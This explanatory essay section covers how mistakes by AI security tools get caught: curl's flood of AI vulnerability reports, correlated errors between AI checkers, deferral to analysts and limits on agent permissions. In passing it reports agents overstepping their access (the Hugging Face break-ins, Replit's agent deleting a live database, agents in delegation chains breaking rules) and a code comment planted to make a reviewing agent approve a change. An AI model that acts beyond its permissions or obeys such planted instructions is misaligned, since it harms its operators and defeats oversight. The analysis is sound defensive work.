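Accuracy scores don't measure $q$. An agent that solves its task by accessing something it shouldn't can get full marks if the test checks only the result. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents published between January 2023 and March 2026. They point out that success at a task doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its scope or respected its permissions. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, "but not yet agents whose authority is bounded".

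An agent can also overreach without anyone tricking it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. So a security team that has found no brittleness in an agent still has to ask what the agent could do with its access and whether anyone would notice in time.

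## Whether checks and people can catch the failures

Anyone can check an AI model's claim that a certain input crashes a program by running the program on that input, but there is no such quick test for a claim that the program is safe. The same unreliable model can therefore be useful for one security task and dangerous for another, depending on how easily someone can catch its mistakes.

### Which mistakes come to light

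| Task | Mistakes that soon come to light | Mistakes that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Reporting a flaw that doesn't exist | Missing a flaw |
| Patching | Writing a patch that doesn't stop the known attack | Stopping the known attack but not a variant of it |
| Alert triage | Passing on a harmless alert | Closing an alert about a real attack |
| Automatic response | Disconnecting a server that people are using | Leaving an intruder alone |

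Running a proof of concept is the quickest check. A tester runs it on the flawed program and then on the repaired one. If only the flawed program crashes, the flaw is real and the repair works against that proof of concept. When an AI writes a proof of concept that doesn't work, as in most of the failed searches that Zhu and colleagues examined, the tester loses a few minutes.

When an AI system misses a flaw, it leaves nothing that a person can run to reveal the miss. In August 2026, other AI systems had reported no further vulnerabilities in curl, the data-transfer tool. AISLE (2026) says that it then submitted 29 findings, of which 28 were valid, and that it found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in its October release. These figures come from a press release, but in it curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, calls the company's findings detailed and accurate. Stenberg (2026), in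 *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reported 13 more confirmed vulnerabilities ten days after curl's October release.

Sometimes it isn't clear what an empty result means. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared AI code reviewers on two programs. One model returned no findings for one program in two of its review roles, but otherwise worked normally. The researchers didn't establish whether the code had no defects, the model had missed them, or something had gone wrong with its output.

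Tests can expose some bad patches. Rerunning the proof of concept shows whether the patch stops that input, and the program's own tests show whether the patch broke anything they cover. But a slightly different input may still get through. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that researchers have AI models search curl's fixes for omissions, and look for similar mistakes elsewhere, as soon as the fixes are announced. Attackers can use AI models in the same way.

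In triage, a team can uncover some missed attacks by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real attacks, the tool might close all ten along with about 9,890 harmless alerts. If analysts then rechecked 500 closed alerts a day, they would have about a 40% chance of drawing at least one attack on the first day and 92% within five days. If the tool missed only one attack a day, the five-day chance would be about 23%. Sampling can therefore reveal within a week that a tool is missing many attacks, provided that the analysts recognise an attack when they see one, but it is slow to reveal rare misses.

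When an automatic response acts on the wrong server, the people using that server will complain, so finding the mistake usually doesn't require checking a sample of responses. But the harm has already started by then, so easy detection is much less useful than it is for a mistaken bug report.

### What curl's maintainers have to check

Curl has an estimated 30 billion installations and a small core team. By the project's count, more than 15% of the security reports it received in earlier years described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. AI had made up many of the reports. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) showed one that described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened.

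The curl project tried to make people check their reports before sending them. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg added a form for reporters to say whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day, and publicly shaming them helped only a little. In January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

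Then the reports became much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) describes invented reports as "practically gone" by October. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate. Many also included a working proof of concept, which used to be hard to write and now takes "a prompt or two".

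But better reports made more work. In May, *The pressure* (2026) said reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. In late October about ten arrived each day. Stenberg says that each takes hours to days to assess, and that good ones take longer than bad ones. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist fairly quickly, but has to think hard about an accurate description of a strange bug. At four hours each, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full-time.

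*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of one batch of reports. On 5 November, Anthropic's open-source scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with inputs to reproduce them. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. They considered 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

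Of the reports, 91% described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Few were therefore nonsense, which VulnCheck's earlier count of rejected reports couldn't show. The 11% is partly due to curl having recently begun to reject vulnerabilities that seemed too unlikely to matter. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but described bugs as vulnerabilities far too often, and he adds that human reporters are also bad at telling the two apart. Running a proof of concept can't correct this, since it can confirm a bug that is of no use to an attacker.

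The maintainers have responded by limiting the attention they give to vulnerability reports. They accepted none in July. The project's account, *What the bliss taught us* (2026), says the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from it. Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to use the flaws.

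### Whether reviewers notice the mistakes

Curl's maintainers caught the backwards report, but they know the code better than almost anyone. The figures also can't show how many wrong reports the maintainers accepted, because an accepted wrong report looks the same as a correct one.

Some wrong AI output gets past professional reviewers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a report prepared for the government by Deloitte Australia that contained references to works that don't exist and an invented court quotation, apparently produced by AI. Checking a reference takes a minute, so nobody can have checked them all. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

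Much of the rest is opinion. Cummings and Khlaaf expect automation bias to make hurried reviewers agree with the machine. Goldfarb predicts that analysts will lose skills. Stenberg suspects that some people who send AI-written code changes to curl don't understand them, and the project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time. In the 2026 experiments on delegation, people who saw an AI fail lowered their estimate of its accuracy only about half as far as they should have, but they weren't analysts at work.

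A security team could measure how well its own analysts catch wrong AI recommendations. It could slip recommendations it knows are wrong into their queue, at quiet times and busy ones, and count how many they approve. If the analysts catch 80% of the mistakes at 50 alerts a day and 30% at 500, the team knows how much the extra alerts weaken their review.

Even an alert reviewer sees only what the AI shows them. An analyst who approves every warning before anyone acts on it can stop false alarms, but will never see the attacks that the tool dismissed as harmless. A company can therefore miss every attack of one kind even if a person approves every action.

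### A second AI as checker

Since people are slow and expensive, some researchers would have another AI do the checking. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection altogether. It concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a model may silently approve the change. It therefore proposes accepting a change only if several independent agents review it and all agree.

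How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Let $m$ be the share of attacks that the first checker misses, and $s$ the share of those that the second one misses as well. Then the share that gets past both is

$$m \times s.$$

If two checks each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both, or two or three in every 1,000. If a shared weakness accounts for four fifths of each check's misses, at least 4% get past both, or at least 40 in every 1,000.

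A second checker also adds false alarms if the team investigates whenever either checker raises a flag. If each wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 harmless alerts and their errors are independent, the false alarms rise from 100 to 199. The team could instead require both to raise a flag, but it would then miss every attack that either checker misses.

In the alert tests by Tsegai and colleagues, 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all five approaches. About nine would have done so if the approaches had missed attacks independently. All five used the same model, so the misses of different models might overlap less.

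In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

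We can't calculate $s$ from these percentages because they leave out how often one model is right where the other is wrong. A checker that can only answer "safe" or "vulnerable" has only one possible wrong answer, so two checkers that are wrong about the same case always agree. The important figure for security is how often both are wrong about the same case.

Tests of voting address this question more directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions, and the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 99.6% of the time. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but nobody can tell which model is right without already knowing the answer.

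*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found something similar with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Programs written by different models often failed on the same inputs. Voting brought less than half the gain it would have if the programs had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single one. Mixing models helped more than having one model write several versions, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. So telling the same model to "act as a sceptical reviewer" probably adds little independence.

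Other results are more encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the Vidoc Security tests, a second model would have found the OpenBSD flaw that GPT-5.4 always missed, but it would not have helped with wolfSSL, where both models made the same mistake.

People may be more independent of each other than models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from older research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. One of the three models, GPT-4o, is also no longer recent.

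When one model checks another, their relative accuracy also matters. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself and underrated those that were more accurate. A company that uses an older, weaker model to filter a new model's findings could therefore discard some of the best findings.

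A team can estimate $s$ by running both checkers on inputs it knows to be attacks. If the first misses 50 of 1,000 attacks and the second misses 40 of those 50, $s$ is 80%, and the second checker catches only 10 more attacks, which hardly justifies its false alarms. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the overlap again after every model update and warns that an attack designed to fool one learned checker may work on the others. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges that no defence fully solves a related problem, in which a comment planted in the code tells the reviewing agent to approve it. Using three agents may not help, because they may all follow the same comment.

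For these reasons, a test that doesn't depend on a model's judgement is better where one exists. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review without a fixed standard of correctness is unreliable because it both misses faults and objects to correct code. Having an AI write the tests doesn't fully solve the problem. The paper cites a 2025 study in which AI-written tests repeated the blind spots of the model that wrote them, while human errors were much more varied.

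### Passing doubtful cases to a person

If analysts can't check everything, the AI system could handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the uncertain ones to a person, which is called *deferral*. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and requests help. This standard makes sense only if the system doesn't request help too often, because a system that sent every alert to an analyst would never fail by it but would save no work.

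Deferral, in which the system passes the judgments it is least confident about to people, depends on how well its confidence scores separate wrong judgments from right ones (their discrimination). For example, an AI might judge 500 alerts a day and get 50 wrong, while analysts have time to recheck 100.

| Stated confidence | Errors the analysts can catch | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 500 alerts | About 10 | About 40 |
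| 98% on 400 alerts, 58% on 100 | About 42 | About 8 |

The two systems in the table are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, but only the second sends the analysts to the alerts where most of its errors are.

Calibration matters too, because the team needs it to choose a cutoff for closing alerts. If the second system gave 99.9% and 96% instead of 98% and 58%, it would still rank the alerts correctly, but a rule that closes everything above 95% would close all 500 without review.

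Rabanser and colleagues also want an agent's confidence to guide whether people act on its answer, verify it or leave the decision to someone else. In their tests, however, confidence improved less at separating right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) than at matching how often agents were right (calibration).

Handing uncertain cases to a person is less dependable when there is an opponent. KataGo's confidence stayed high during the ring attack, so a rule based on that confidence would not have handed the decision to a person. Disagreement between two models can be an extra warning sign, but it won't appear when both have the same blind spot. An attacker could also fill the analysts' queue with hundreds of ambiguous but harmless events before starting the real attack.

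### Limits on what an agent can do

A company that follows the five governments' advice to expect unexpected behaviour from AI agents has to limit the damage from mistakes it can't foresee. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for managing AI risk. Pan and colleagues summarise it as saying that an organisation should decide who is accountable, study the setting where it uses the system, test and monitor the system, and reduce the risks it finds. A 2026 NIST draft adds a testing method in which an organisation states its objectives, builds evaluations for its own setting, takes measurements, then questions the evidence.

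Pan and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues describe more concrete safeguards, and each has gaps.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Actions outside the agent's job, whatever the cause | Bad decisions within its job, such as closing a real alert |
| A separate program that approves or blocks each action | Actions that break a written rule | Harmful actions that no rule forbids |
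| Reversible actions | Mistakes that someone notices and can undo | Unnoticed mistakes, leaked data, time lost in an outage |
| Trials before full use | Frequent failures in ordinary work | Rare failures and opponents who adapt |
| Tests on altered inputs | Sensitivity to changes the testers thought of | Changes they didn't think of |
| Human approval | Proposals that look wrong to the reviewer | Plausible mistakes, and whatever the AI never proposes |

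Pan and colleagues suggest describing the agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. The company should enforce these restrictions so that the agent can't override them. Replit's agent ignored its instructions, but it could not have deleted the live database if it had lacked the access to do so. Restricting access also limits overreach and the damage from prompt injection, because the restrictions apply regardless of why the agent attempts an action.

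Delegation can weaken such limits. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed work down a chain to other agents. In some arrangements, agents in longer chains completed more tasks but also broke more rules about what they were allowed to do.

In a staged trial, the agent first works in a closed test environment and may later make recommendations without acting on them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves on to live systems. Even if an agent handles 1,000 trial cases without a mistake, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At 10,000 alerts a day, that would be 30 daily mistakes, and an opponent who changes the mix of cases could cause more.

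Rabanser and colleagues also want tests that vary between runs, with renamed data fields, reordered answers and tools that sometimes fail. These random changes are good for exposing an agent that breaks when a log format changes, but much worse for finding the one arrangement of code that hides a flaw, for the same reasons that random noise was a poor test of image classifiers.

Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues say an organisation should retest the affected parts whenever it changes a prompt, model, tool or rule, because the old evidence may no longer apply. That could be a lot of work if a security product changes every week.

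How reliable an agent has to be depends on what happens to its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, since a person can correct it, but they would consider it unacceptable on its own. Let $e$ be the agent's error rate and $r$ the share of errors that a reviewer catches. The share that takes effect is

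$$e(1-r).$$

If 10% of an agent's actions are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, wrong actions that take effect make up 2% of the total. Without the reviewer, the agent would need an error rate of 2% to do equally well. But if the reviewer is overloaded and catches only 20% of the errors, the figure rises to 8%, close to the 10% that would take effect with no review. A company that wants to use human review to justify a weaker agent therefore has to know what share of the errors its reviewers catch.

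Good reliability scores aren't enough either. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

### When there is no time to ask

Many defenders object that human approval defeats the purpose of automation, because a fast intruder may finish before anyone approves a response. This objection is strongest when an attack is in progress. A maintainer who spends a day on a bug report also gives attackers time, but releasing a patch as careless as the one in the backwards curl report would be worse than waiting.

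For responses, the choice depends on the costs of both mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a warning is real, $L$ the extra loss from waiting if it is, and $H$ the harm from acting if it isn't. Acting at once is better on average when

$$pL > (1-p)H.$$

In the example where only 8% of warnings are real, acting at once makes sense only if waiting on a real warning would do at least 11.5 times as much harm as responding to a false one. Locking an employee's account for an hour could easily meet that threshold, but disconnecting a server that a hospital needs for surgery probably wouldn't. If a better detector raised the share of real warnings to half, acting at once would make sense whenever waiting on a real warning would do more harm than responding to a false one.

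A company can let the AI take small, reversible steps immediately and have a person decide on the rest. For example, an agent might isolate one laptop at once but ask before shutting down a whole department. An analyst then reviews the first step while the intruder is already cut off from that laptop. People have to decide in advance, without time pressure, which steps are small enough for the AI to take alone.

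This arrangement gives attackers a new way to do harm. If they learn what makes the agent lock an account, they can get every employee's account locked and shut the company out of its own systems. The company could allow the agent to lock only ten accounts an hour without approval. But if an intruder has stolen 50 accounts, the other 40 will stay open for the rest of that hour unless someone answers the phone and approves locking them.
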